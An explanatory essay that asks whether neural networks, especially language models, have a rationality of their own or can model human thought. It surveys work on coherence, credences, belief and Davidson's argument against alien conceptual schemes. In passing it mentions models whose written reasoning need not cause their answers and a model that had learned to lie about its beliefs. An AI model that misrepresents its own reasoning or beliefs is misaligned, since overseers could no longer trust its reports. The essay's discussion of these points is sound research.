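# Do Neural Networks Have Their Own Form of Rationality, or Do They Model Human Thought?

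## What do the two claims say?

Artificial neural networks are computer systems made of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain, that acquire their abilities through training instead of following rules written by a programmer. The most prominent today are language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models write software, prove theorems and discuss almost any subject in fluent prose, and their success has renewed interest in two claims. The distinctness claim is that trained networks have a form of rationality distinct from the human kind. The modelling claim is that the workings of such networks can explain how people think.

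Both claims are hard to assess as stated, because "rational", "distinct" and "model" each have several meanings. A person can accept either claim in one sense and reject it in another.

### Neural networks and language models

Each unit in a neural network holds a number, its activation, and affects other units through connections. Every connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that determines how strongly one unit raises or lowers the next unit's activation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the influence of one unit on another is usually the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight. A unit with activation 1 therefore contributes 0.02 through a connection of weight 0.02. The receiving unit adds up these contributions and converts the total into its own activation, for instance by switching on only when the total passes 0.65. A small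 network that connects each of 100 input units to each of 100 output units has 10,000 weights, and large modern networks have billions or trillions.

Nobody could choose so many numbers by hand, so training finds them by correcting errors. Suppose that the input units stand for traits such as having hooves and the output units stand for kinds of animal. A program presents the traits of a horse, compares the activation of the "horse" unit with the desired value, and changes each weight leading to that unit by a small amount:

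change in weight = learning rate × (desired activation − actual activation) × activation of the sending unit

If the "horse" unit reaches 0.4 where it should reach 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight from a fully active "has hooves" unit rises by 0.06. Weights from inactive units stay the same because those units did not contribute to the error. In networks with intermediate layers, backpropagation calculates how much each intermediate unit contributed to the error and adjusts its weights accordingly. After many repetitions, the network classifies horses well, and what it has learned is stored in its weights rather than in a list of rules about horses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes how, for this reason, such networks have long been central to a dispute over whether thought needs symbols.

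A language model is a neural network whose basic training task is to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the task as computing a probability for every possible continuation of a text:

P(next token | all preceding tokens)

After "To be or not to", the model should give the token "be" a high probability. It writes by choosing a likely token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention updates the numbers for one token using the numbers for others. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can connect "it" with "class". In the first stage of training, the model learns to predict tokens from text that often runs to trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not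 reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further on sample conversations and people's rankings of its answers.

Many developers now add a training stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model practices on problems with checkable answers. The model writes out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer, which a program checks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives several examples of checkers, including a list of correct answers, a test of whether software runs properly, and a program that verifies mathematical proofs. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple scheme in which a correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. If a model tries 17 × 24 sixteen times and five attempts end in the correct answer, 408, training shifts the weights to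 make the reasoning in those five attempts more likely.

A model can learn to reach 408 without being shown how. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, was rewarded for correct answers and for following a required layout, but not for the quality of its steps. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that it still learned to check and reconsider its own work. This matters for both claims because learning to predict text, most of which people wrote, makes a model write more like people, while a reward for correct answers does not. An unusual method of reaching 408 gets the same reward as the one taught in school, although the model has already been trained on human text. The reward also doesn't guarantee that the written steps produce the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning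 that an outsider can check from reasoning on which the answer depends, and a model could have either one without the other.

Concluding from this that language models "only predict tokens" is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The inference overlooks the later stages of training, and it treats the task that shaped a system as a full account of what it does. Natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, for example, but that doesn't explain how a bat finds moths in the dark. To explain that, a biologist has to study the bat's sonar.

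### Four senses of "rational"

In everyday speech, calling someone rational can mean that their opinions fit together. Philosophers call this structural rationality, or coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. An observer can tell that these beliefs conflict without knowing anything about her cooking. Coherence also applies to credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. For example, a person's credence that it will rain and her credence that it will not should add up to 1.

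Someone can satisfy every such requirement and still be unreasonable. Imagine a man who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and therefore that he can fly. His beliefs fit together, but he has no evidence for them. He lacks responsiveness to reasons, which philosophers also call substantive rationality. The philosopher Daniel Fogal gives the example of a gambler who bets everything he has on a fair coin landing heads, which is irrational in this sense even if all his attitudes are consistent. A person can also be incoherent even when her evidence permits each of her beliefs. Suppose her evidence permits a credence of either 0.60 or 0.61 in some statement, and so either 0.40 or 0.39 in its negation. If she settles on 0.61 for the statement and 0.40 for the negation, the evidence permits each number, but they add up to 1.01 rather than 1.

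Economists and computer scientists more often mean that a rational system is effective at reaching its goals. Their usual measure is expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rational choice is the action with the highest total. If only money matters, a 50% chance of $100 has an expected value of $50, so it is better than a certain $40. This rule has roots in coherence, because decision theorists derived it from axioms about rational choice, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) notes. But a coherent system can still fail to reach its goals. A driver who wants to reach Lyon and takes the left fork because she believes it leads there is coherent, but she is not effective if the fork leads to Geneva. This sense of rationality also assumes less about a system's mind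 than the other three do, since a chess program can be extremely good at winning whether or not it has any beliefs that could be coherent.

Resource rationality, the last of the four senses, measures a way of thinking by the quality of the decisions it produces, with a deduction for the time and memory it uses. Finding the best action takes both, and an answer that comes too late is of little use. A chess player with ten seconds left does well to play a safe move that comes to mind at once, even if an hour's analysis would have turned up a better one. Ku and colleagues note that the same approach can be used to decide how many more tokens a language model should generate to answer a question. Some human habits that look like errors beside an ideal reasoner may be good policy for a mind with human limits, and the same defence might apply to a network with quite different limits.

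### What would make a network's reasoning distinct?

A network might use concepts that people don't. A weather-forecasting network could track a combination of pressure, humidity and wind that no meteorologist has named, and rely on it as heavily as meteorologists rely on the concept of a cold front.

A neural network might share human concepts but use different procedures. Similarly, two bookkeepers can add the same column of numbers, one with pencil and paper and the other with an abacus, but take different steps to reach the total.

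A neural network might instead have different standards of good reasoning. Some evidence would then support a conclusion for a person but not for the network, and the network would not be making a mistake.

A neural network would have a distinct rationality in the strong sense only if different standards applied to its reasoning. Rationality concerns how well someone reasons, and the same rules of arithmetic apply to both bookkeepers. If their totals differ, at least one of them has made a mistake. Likewise, however strange the weather network's concepts are, its forecasts can be judged by the same measure as those of meteorologists. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms. Her claim is about how these systems operate, so one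 can fully accept it and still hold that the same standards apply to people and machines.

Persistent error, different limits and different goals can all look like a difference in standards. A gambler who expects tails because the coin has just landed heads five times departs from probability theory, but his error does not give him a rationality of his own. Humans and machines should both make the best use of the resources they have, so a machine that examines a million chess positions a second should not copy a human player's rules of thumb. Two agents who both maximise expected utility will choose differently if they value different things. To establish the strong claim, one therefore has to rule out error, limits and goals as explanations for a network's unusual answer, and then explain why that answer counts as a good one.

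### Three uses of a network as a model

The modelling claim also comes in weaker and stronger versions. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (Suzuki and Sugawara, 2026) distinguishes them using ideas from the philosophy of science.

In the weakest sense, a model only has to predict behaviour. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the movements of the planets accurately, even though it placed the Earth at the centre of the universe and did not explain what caused those movements. A network could likewise predict people's answers without explaining what produces them. Centaur, a language model that researchers trained further on records of people's choices in psychology experiments, is a well-known attempt at such prediction.

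A model can also show that a type of mechanism could be enough to produce something, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. Suzuki and Sugawara illustrate this with the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of token on a grid and let each one move according to a mild preference, for example that a third of its neighbours be of its own type. The tokens separated into blocks. This undermined the belief that segregation must come from strong prejudice, but the grid did not represent any real city, so it could not show why actual cities are segregated. Similarly, a network that learned grammar from text alone would count against the idea that no learner could do so without inborn knowledge of grammar, but it would not show how children do it. Even this limited conclusion requires a credible scenario, and critics can reasonably ask whether a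 learner with access to trillions of words is a credible stand-in for any human one.

A how-actually explanation is much more demanding because it must identify the mechanism that people actually have. Under the criterion that Suzuki and Sugawara adopt, the model must take in the same kind of input as people, perform the relevant task, predict human behaviour broadly, and have internal states that correspond to those of the brain. Because no two human brains match exactly, the criterion allows the kinds of mathematical transformation that relate one person's brain to another's. It is also unclear whether an opaque network can explain anything, a difficulty that *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses. Researchers can at least alter the inside of a network and observe the result more freely than anyone can with a living brain.

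### Birds, aeroplanes and levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels. Flight makes the distinction easy to see.

| Level | Question | Bird | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem does the system solve, and what would an ideal solution be? | Staying in the air: lift against weight, thrust against drag | The same |
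| Algorithmic | By what procedure does it approach that solution? | Flapping and soaring | Steady engine thrust over fixed wings |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry the procedure out? | Muscles, bones and feathers | Metal, fuel and turbines |

In *Aerodynamics For Cognition*, the psychologist Tom Griffiths is looking for principles of thought that would constrain any intelligent system, whatever it was made of. He compares them to aerodynamics, which applies to jets as well as wings, so studying wings can teach us something about both. He disagrees with people who cite aeroplanes as proof that engineers need not study nature.

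Suppose a doctor and a network both estimate, from the same test results, how likely a patient is to have a disease. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a credence in light of new evidence, gives the ideal answer for both. The network may approach that answer through millions of multiplications that correspond to nothing in the doctor's thinking. Both claims are true in this case, because the network's reasoning differs from the doctor's in procedure but can still serve as a model of it at the computational level, which describes the problem they both face and what a good solution looks like.

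Good answers alone do not show at which level two systems agree. A doctor whose estimates follow Bayes' rule may be applying the rule or may have habits that happen to approximate it. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) make this point about people in general in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* The lower two levels also tend to be harder to separate in a neural network than in an aeroplane, because the network's weights are both its parts and its procedure.

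The strong form of the distinctness claim is harder to combine with the modelling claim. Standards of good reasoning belong to the computational level because they determine what an ideal solution is. A network with its own standards could not be a model of human thought at that level, though it might be one at a lower level. A penguin's wing has much the same bones as a gull's, but the penguin uses it to swim. The comparison is loose, since the birds differ in their task and not in a standard of reasoning, but it shows that two systems can share machinery while differing at the computational level.

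Participants in the debate fall into loose camps. Some, like Mitchell, stress how foreign the networks' mechanisms are. Sceptics see mostly memorised patterns and little reasoning to compare. Cognitive scientists such as Griffiths and colleagues regard networks as increasingly complete accounts of how human minds approximate ideal solutions. Suzuki and Sugawara divide linguists into insulationists, who consider language models irrelevant to human language, eliminativists, who would let them replace traditional theories, and conciliationists, who use them to test those theories.

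## Do the norms of rationality apply to neural networks?

Philosophers call something irrational if it falls short of standards of reasoning that apply to it, and arational if no such standards apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a thermostat that turns on the heating in a heatwave is arational, even though it is broken. If all neural networks are like the thermostat, the distinctness claim fails, because a system with no rationality cannot have a distinct form of it.

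Good performance does not settle whether the norms of rationality apply to neural networks, since a thermostat can perform well too. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) instead ask whether language models have internal states, such as beliefs, that can be criticized as reasoning. They argue that coherence norms apply to some language models but not others.

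### Which networks could have beliefs?

Their argument starts from the claim that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, no matter how much the belief helps them cook, while someone who only imagines it has not. A state that does not have truth as its standard is not a belief, even if it represents the world.

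A pre-trained model has learned only to predict text. The function of its internal states is to help it match the probabilities of words in the training data. If a simple but false picture of the world gave better predictions than a true one, it would serve that function better. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model has no beliefs. There is also no reason it should be coherent, since its task is to predict the writing of people who constantly contradict one another.

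Fine-tuning, the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, can change what the internal states are for. When people rate answers partly for truthfulness, training favours states that contribute to true answers. Truth then becomes part of the standard for those states, so they can be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues think that adding a camera or training on text chosen for its truth might have the same effect. The coherence norm follows from the norm of truth because a system whose beliefs aim at truth ought not to believe both a claim and its negation, which cannot both be true.

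The inference from ratings to truth is questionable. As Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, people reward what they take to be true, so a misconception that the raters share will earn a good rating. Rewards for checkable answers avoid this problem, because 17 × 24 is 408 whatever anyone thinks, but they cover only some subjects. Moreover, aiming at truth may be necessary for belief, but it cannot be sufficient. A thermometer has no beliefs, even though its manufacturer adjusts it until its readings are accurate and a false reading is a defect.

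Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that coherence alone is too weak to identify a belief. They also require a belief-like state to track the truth, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model writes. This standard is hard to meet in practice. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes, small programs meant to detect from a network's activity whether it treats a statement as true. Probes that worked on a set of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they had probably picked up something other than truth.

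### How to get a credence from next-token probabilities

The probabilities a language model gives to tokens are not credences. A high probability that "Paris" comes next in a sentence is not a degree of belief in any claim about Paris. Hofweber and colleagues connect token probabilities to credences through what they call the Minimal Assent Connection. The basic idea is to ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and measure the probability it gives to the answer "yes".

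That number alone would be too low, because the model might also agree with "yeah" or "indeed". Adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing helps, but the total is still too low if the model sometimes avoids the question, for instance by answering that an AI cannot discuss such matters. The final definition therefore leaves evasions out:

credence in p = probability of assent ÷ (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

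Suppose someone asks a model whether it will rain in Lyon tomorrow. The model gives a total probability of 0.56 to answers that agree, 0.24 to answers that disagree, and 0.20 to evasions. Excluding evasions, its credence in rain is 0.56 ÷ 0.80, or 0.70. When asked whether it is true that it will not rain, the model gives 0.36 to agreement and 0.44 to disagreement, for a credence of 0.45. The definition does not require the two credences to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out that requirement because a measure that guaranteed coherence could not detect incoherence.

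One traditional objection to credences of 0.70 in rain and 0.45 in no rain is that an agent who bets according to them will lose money. If a bet pays 1 when a claim is true and nothing otherwise, she will pay 0.70 for a bet on rain and 0.45 for a bet on no rain, or 1.15 in total. Exactly one of the bets will win, so she gets back 1 and loses 0.15 whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

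This argument has less force against a system that neither owns money nor places bets. Hofweber and colleagues rely instead on accuracy, which is relevant to any system that aims at truth. They measure inaccuracy with the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Credences of 0.70 in rain and 0.45 in no rain score 0.293 if it rains and 0.793 if it does not. Lowering both by 0.075 gives 0.625 and 0.375, which add up to 1 and score 0.281 and 0.781. The coherent pair is more accurate in either case, so the agent could have known before checking the weather that her credences were less accurate than they could have been. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce proved that for every set of credences that violates the axioms of probability, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever turns out to be true.

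The accuracy argument is sound for anything that has credences and aims at truth, but it is less certain that the Minimal Assent Connection measures credences. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) describe three usual kinds of technique for measuring a model's credences: asking it for a number, asking it the same question many times and counting the answers, and using the probabilities of tokens such as "true" and "false". They think it plausible that language models have credences, but they warn that all these techniques might fail to detect them. For example, the probability of "yes" could reflect how people tend to answer questions with that wording. Hofweber and colleagues also restrict their measure to the beliefs a model reveals in its answers, so it would give the wrong result for a model that had learned to lie.

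### Must a thinker be rational?

In *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational. But if ChatGPT thinks, they argue, it is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT does not think.

According to Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's *How LLMs Might Think* (2026), Stoljar and Zhang count a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the belief it ends with. This is different from coherence. They think ChatGPT fails this test because its evidence is only about words. For example, the fact that "Paris" usually follows "the capital of France is" is evidence about English, but they deny that it supports a conclusion about France. Treating it as if it did would confuse a word with the thing it names.

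Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that thinkers must be rational, because a bad inference is still an inference, and inferring is a way of thinking. A teacher who finds an invalid step in a student's proof does not conclude that the student failed to reason. They also imagine a lioness that has learned to attack giraffes stuck in deep sand. One morning she misjudges the depth of the sand and a giraffe kicks her in the head, but she still drew a conclusion.

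These examples do not refute Stoljar and Zhang, who allow that thinkers make mistakes. They consider a supposed thinker that never responds correctly to its evidence, and it is hard to see what would justify calling such a thing a thinker. However, a system that drew correct conclusions a third of the time would also fail their definition of rationality, since most of its inferences would be wrong, even though it sometimes responded correctly to its evidence. To show that ChatGPT does not think, they therefore need to show that it gets almost nothing right.

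This claim is hard to defend even for the ChatGPT of 2024. People also learn most of their geography from text, and the fact that many books name Paris as the capital of France is good evidence that it is. The claim is even harder to defend for models trained since then, some of which write proofs that a program verifies step by step. Each line of a verified proof follows from earlier ones, as correct inference requires.

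Stoljar and Zhang can still reply that if a model's internal states are about nothing except tokens, even a perfect proof contains only correct predictions of symbols and no inferences about numbers. So better performance cannot defeat their argument without an account of what the internal states are about. Millière and Buckner discuss one such account, in which fine-tuning for factual accuracy gives a model's states the function of representing the world. If that is right, newer models do draw correct inferences about the world, and Stoljar and Zhang's claim about how ChatGPT responds to evidence is false of them. Even on Stoljar and Zhang's own view, the claim is awkward, because a system that reasons correctly about words would seem to be a thinker, though one that thinks only about words.

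### How coherent are language models in practice?

An incoherent language model might be reasoning badly, or it might have faithfully learned the contradictions in its training data. Hofweber and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell which with ordinary models, because nobody controls the text they learn from. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, controlled the text by training small language models from scratch on an invented language. It has 200 names and two relations, which can be read as "comes before" and "comes after". The relations follow a simple logic in which, if a comes before b and b comes before c, then a comes before c.

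The models learned from consistent texts, but their degrees of belief still violated the rules of logic and probability. A voting paradox may explain why. For example, three texts might rank the same items as a, b, c; as b, c, a; and as c, a, b. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. If a model follows the majority on each pair, its combined ranking is circular.

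Betz and Richardson then had the models write new texts that expressed their provisional beliefs, and trained them further on those texts. The models' beliefs gradually became more coherent, although nobody had added a component to enforce coherence. This result counts against the idea that networks trained only to predict words must remain incoherent. It does not show that coherence norms apply to these models, because a system can satisfy a norm without being subject to it, as two thermometers on the same wall do when their readings agree.

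Large models trained on ordinary text did less well in an experiment by Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 for the probabilities of 24 pairs of events, half of them about English weather and half about politics. They asked about each event and about combinations of the two, and put the answers into formulas that must equal zero for anyone who is coherent. For example:

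P(rainy) + P(cold and not rainy) − P(rainy or cold) = 0

All four models deviated from zero, though the larger model in each family deviated less. As with human judgements, formulas with more plus signs than minus signs came out too high.

Zhu and Griffiths think this could happen even if the underlying probabilities were coherent. Psychologists have proposed that people judge an event's probability by drawing a few mental samples of it, then adjusting the result towards 0.5 because the samples are so few. Suppose the three underlying probabilities in the formula are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50. With ten samples and a small adjustment, the average reported probabilities are 0.33, 0.25 and 0.50, and the formula gives 0.08 instead of zero. If language models do something similar, their incoherent answers are poor evidence of incoherent beliefs. A cruder explanation is also possible. A system that answered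 0.5 to everything would show much the same pattern in the formulas, though the models did vary their answers.

A model's choices can also reveal its beliefs. *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases from each of four medical tasks. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. A model estimated the probability that the patient had the condition and, in a separate conversation, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

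If the stated probability includes all the information a model has about a patient, also knowing its choice should not improve predictions of whether the patient is ill. If a doctor reports a 30% risk for two patients but diagnoses only the one who turns out to be ill, and this keeps happening, she evidently knows something she has left out of her reports. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. Taking the choice into account reduced the error in predicting the patient's true condition by about 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5 or 6% for the other models.

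The models did better on a test of whether they were more likely to make a diagnosis when they stated a higher risk. Nine combinations clearly passed, six were borderline and one failed. A final test checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with each other. If 40% of patients are over 50 and have a 20% risk, and the rest have a 5% risk, then the overall risk must be 11%. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a simple statistical program that Yamin and colleagues used for comparison. Models that did well on the tests of choice did not always do well on this one, so a model can act sensibly on inconsistent probabilities. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) similarly reports that models' decisions about whether to take on a task were approximately rational, given their own stated chances of success.

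The most recent models look considerably more coherent in their choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put 16 questions about each of 500 cases to nine models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. They did this for kidney disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They tried to explain all 16 answers with a single number per case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For the most capable models, predictions based on that number put pairs of cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable.

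Smolin and Wilder also posed the same choice in different words. A rule to act when the probability exceeds one third is equivalent, for someone indifferent to risk, to a bet that wins two points or loses one. It is also equivalent to being told that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models' thresholds often changed with the wording, but the strongest models' thresholds hardly changed. However, all the questions about a case concern the same event, so these tests would not detect a model with a credence of 0.70 in rain and 0.45 in no rain. Smolin and Wilder cite another 2026 paper, in which Chen and colleagues argue that models' stated probabilities are still inconsistent.

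Whether a network is incoherent also depends on whether the beliefs belong to the network or to each conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, the line of reasoning a model happened to start with accounted for about half of the variation in its final probabilities. If one conversation yields 0.70 for rain and another yields 0.45 for no rain, each conversation may be a separate, coherent believer, just as two friends can disagree about the weather without either being irrational. Most tests of coherence use separate conversations for their questions, and so treat the network, rather than the conversation, as the believer.

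### Can a language model respond to evidence?

Heinzelmann (2024), in *Rationality is not coherence*, would deny that any degree of coherence amounts to rationality. She argues that coherence norms can be impossible to satisfy together. One norm requires people to intend what they judge they ought to do, and another requires them to keep their intentions over time, other things being equal. Suppose someone has resolved to take a job but now judges that she ought to decline it. Roughly, the first norm requires her to intend to decline, and the second requires her to keep intending to accept, unless the words "other things being equal" exempt her. Heinzelmann thinks the problem disappears if being rational means responding to one's available reasons, because those reasons determine which intention to have.

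Her conflict concerns intentions, so it doesn't affect the accuracy argument for coherent credences. But coherence is clearly not enough, as the example of the man who believes he is Superman shows. A network could likewise assign fully coherent credences to the claims in a fairy tale.

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that today's language models can update their beliefs on evidence, since they find it unclear what would count as evidence for a model. Engineers can retrain a model so that it gives up a false belief, but they are changing it from outside, much as a blow to the head might change a person's mind. On this view, language models are subject to norms about how their beliefs fit together but not to the norm of updating on evidence. That would be a peculiar kind of rationality, governed by only some of the norms that govern human rationality. The view seems too narrow, though, because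 Hofweber and colleagues accept that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a user who types a patient's test results into a chatbot appears to be telling it something.

Gottlieb and colleagues would not accept that this makes the chatbot rational. They suspect that language models, if they think at all, think only by association. Arguments do not change associations. Someone who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may feel queasy at the smell of it even after learning that poison caused the sickness. Repeated exposure to lutefisk without getting sick can weaken the association, as can pairing lutefisk with something pleasant. Gottlieb and colleagues compare training to these processes. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will stop if it is trained on enough text in which people sleep peacefully, and one that calls questions stupid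 will stop if raters give those responses low scores.

The comparison is reasonable for training, but we can infer little from it about what a trained model does within a conversation. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that conversation does not change a model's transitions by rational means either, though they admit that this case is the hardest to classify. Betz and Richardson's results with small models give some reason to doubt this. When they introduced a new fact, models that continued to train on their own texts also adjusted related beliefs, roughly as probability theory requires, though this still involved changing the models' weights. A more direct test would leave the weights unchanged. Suppose a user mentions once that the laboratory mixed up a patient's blood samples. If the model withdraws every conclusion that depended on the blood test and keeps those that rested on the X-ray,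 it is hard to describe the change as the fading of an association.

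## Could a machine reason in a way people could never understand?

A neural network might meet the norms of rationality and still reason in a way no person could follow. M. Beatrice Fazi, who works on the philosophy of computing at the University of Sussex, has developed one of the most ambitious arguments that machine thought is foreign to ours in this way. The best-known objection dates from the 1970s, when the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody could have good reason to believe in a mind whose thinking was wholly foreign to their own.

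### Abstractions with no human counterpart

One of the examples in Fazi's *Beyond Human* (2021) comes from the board game Go. DeepMind trained its program AlphaGo on millions of moves from past games, and in 2016 the program defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Within days it played better than any human. Fazi objects to calling the program superhuman because the word suggests that it has more of what human players have. She would call it non-human.

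Fazi's other main example is handwriting. A person might recognise a zero as an upright oval. A network that has learned from thousands of scanned zeros detects complicated patterns of darker and lighter pixels, which it processes as tables of numbers. Fazi argues that people could not have formed these abstractions even if they had tried.

She calls human and machine abstractions incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure. The word comes from Greek geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. In 1962 the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to successive scientific theories. For instance, "mass" does not mean quite the same thing in Einstein's physics as in Newton's, so translating one theory into the other loses something.

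Fazi proposes a more radical version of the idea for people and machines. She argues that two parties need some common experience to share an abstraction, and that people and computers have none. Engineers who try to explain a network in human terms may therefore find that "there is nothing to translate", because its abstractions never had a human version.

The handwriting example shows less than this, because it compares a person's description of a zero with a network's arithmetic. When a person looks at a zero, cells in her eyes and brain also respond to patches of light and dark, and she cannot report what they do. Her description, "an upright oval," summarizes the result of that activity, and an equally simple description might fit the network. AlphaGo Zero is a better example, since it developed its style of play without using human games. But people can tell that it plays well only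 because its training used the same definition of winning that they use. So the example is evidence that a machine can have unfamiliar concepts or procedures, but not that it can have a separate standard of good play.

The premise about common experience also looks too strong. Someone blind from birth can learn that orange is closer to red than to blue, and can reason correctly from it. She shares many other experiences with sighted people, but she did not need to see colours to understand how they are related.

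### Davidson's argument

Davidson starts from what he called radical interpretation, in which a linguist tries to understand a speaker of an unknown language without a dictionary. The speaker utters the same sentence whenever it starts to rain, so she guesses that it means "It is raining". Her guess assumes that he can tell when it is raining. If he were always wrong about the weather, the sentence could just as well mean "It is dry". She needs to know what he believes to work out what he means, and vice versa. Davidson's principle of charity says that she must therefore assume the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent, and look for meanings that fit this assumption.

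Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, uses this method against the idea that different minds could organise the world through radically different systems of concepts, or conceptual schemes. His argument has roughly this form:

1. If a being had a completely different conceptual scheme, we could not translate its language into ours.
2. We have reason to think that something has a language, or reasons at all, only if we can interpret it.
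3. We can interpret it only by treating most of its beliefs as true and most of its inferences as reasonable, by our own lights.
4. So we could never have reason to think that a being reasons but does so within a completely different scheme.

Premise 1 makes a vague idea testable. Kuhn wrote that scientists before and after a scientific revolution work in different worlds. Davidson points out that Kuhn describes the older world perfectly well in modern English, and a difference that someone can describe is not total.

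The obvious objection to premise 2 is that a language might describe the world truly and still defy translation. Davidson replies that we have no idea what "true" would mean for such a language. He relies on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a definition of truth for a language to imply a statement like this one for every sentence in it:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

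The second half translates the first. Davidson argues that without any translation, we would not understand what it is for the German sentence to be true.

Premise 3 also covers smaller differences. In Davidson's example, a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls differ in the position of the smaller mast. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, he probably sees the mast correctly but uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You can conclude this only because you both agree about nearly everything else, including that there is a boat. If all his beliefs seemed false to you, you couldn't tell what any of them was about.

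Premise 2 is the weakest. In 1986 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked his readers to imagine people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine and so could never understand general relativity. If they accepted Davidson's argument, they would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to understand. But if physicists told them when an eclipse would happen, and it happened on time, these people would have reason to think that the physicists were reasoning well in a way they could not follow. People could be in the same position with a machine. They would still have to understand its predictions, so its thinking would not be wholly foreign to them, but much of it could be.

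Ludwig, a philosopher who has written extensively on Davidson, raises a related doubt. He accepts that language is public and that speakers are by nature open to interpretation, but he questions whether this supports Davidson's further assumption that an interpreter could succeed with so little evidence.

### One world or three?

Denson (2025), in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, uses Davidson's argument against Fazi's more recent work on language models. Fazi argued in a 2024 article that a model's words do not refer to anything outside it. The model can connect the English word "sea" with the Italian "mare", but it cannot connect either word with childhood summers by the Mediterranean. It does have a structured whole of relations between words, which Fazi describes as "not the world as such but a world". She draws here on Immanuel Kant, who held that a mind has to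 unite its representations before it can know anything. Fazi thinks that a language model achieves this kind of unity without being a self.

Denson agrees with her that language models produce real language, but he denies that they have a world of their own. When a model invents a book or an event, which people call a hallucination, readers notice the error only because they understand and accept many other statements. If a model had a separate world, it would not make recognisable mistakes about ours.

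Denson also denies that the difficulty of putting a model's internal numbers into words shows that it has a different conceptual scheme, since nobody expects a brain's electrical activity to translate directly into English either. He suspects that a model trained on enough writing from the Mediterranean would associate the word "sea" with childhood memories about as well as most speakers of English or Italian do.

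This use of Davidson has a gap. Davidson's interpreter has to know which sentences a speaker holds true, but Denson does not think that language models believe anything. Denson appeals instead to the people who wrote the training data, whose beliefs shape the output as a whole. That would explain why the output is about our world, but it would explain little about how the model reasons. A model could write ordinary English while relying on internal concepts that none of those writers had.

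Fazi, in *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, replies that hallucinations are errors only for the people who read them. When a model invents a citation, it has continued the text in a probable way, as it always does. She argues that people and machines exchange tokens but not necessarily meanings. She distinguishes a human world, a machine world, and a shared world that the two would have to build together, as people would with visitors from another planet. She rejects the charge of relativism, the view that truth depends on one's conceptual scheme, and says that comparing the two kinds of thought is difficult but possible. She thinks Davidson was wrong to treat interpretation as a kind of translation, because people can come to understand a foreign term with no equivalent in their own language.

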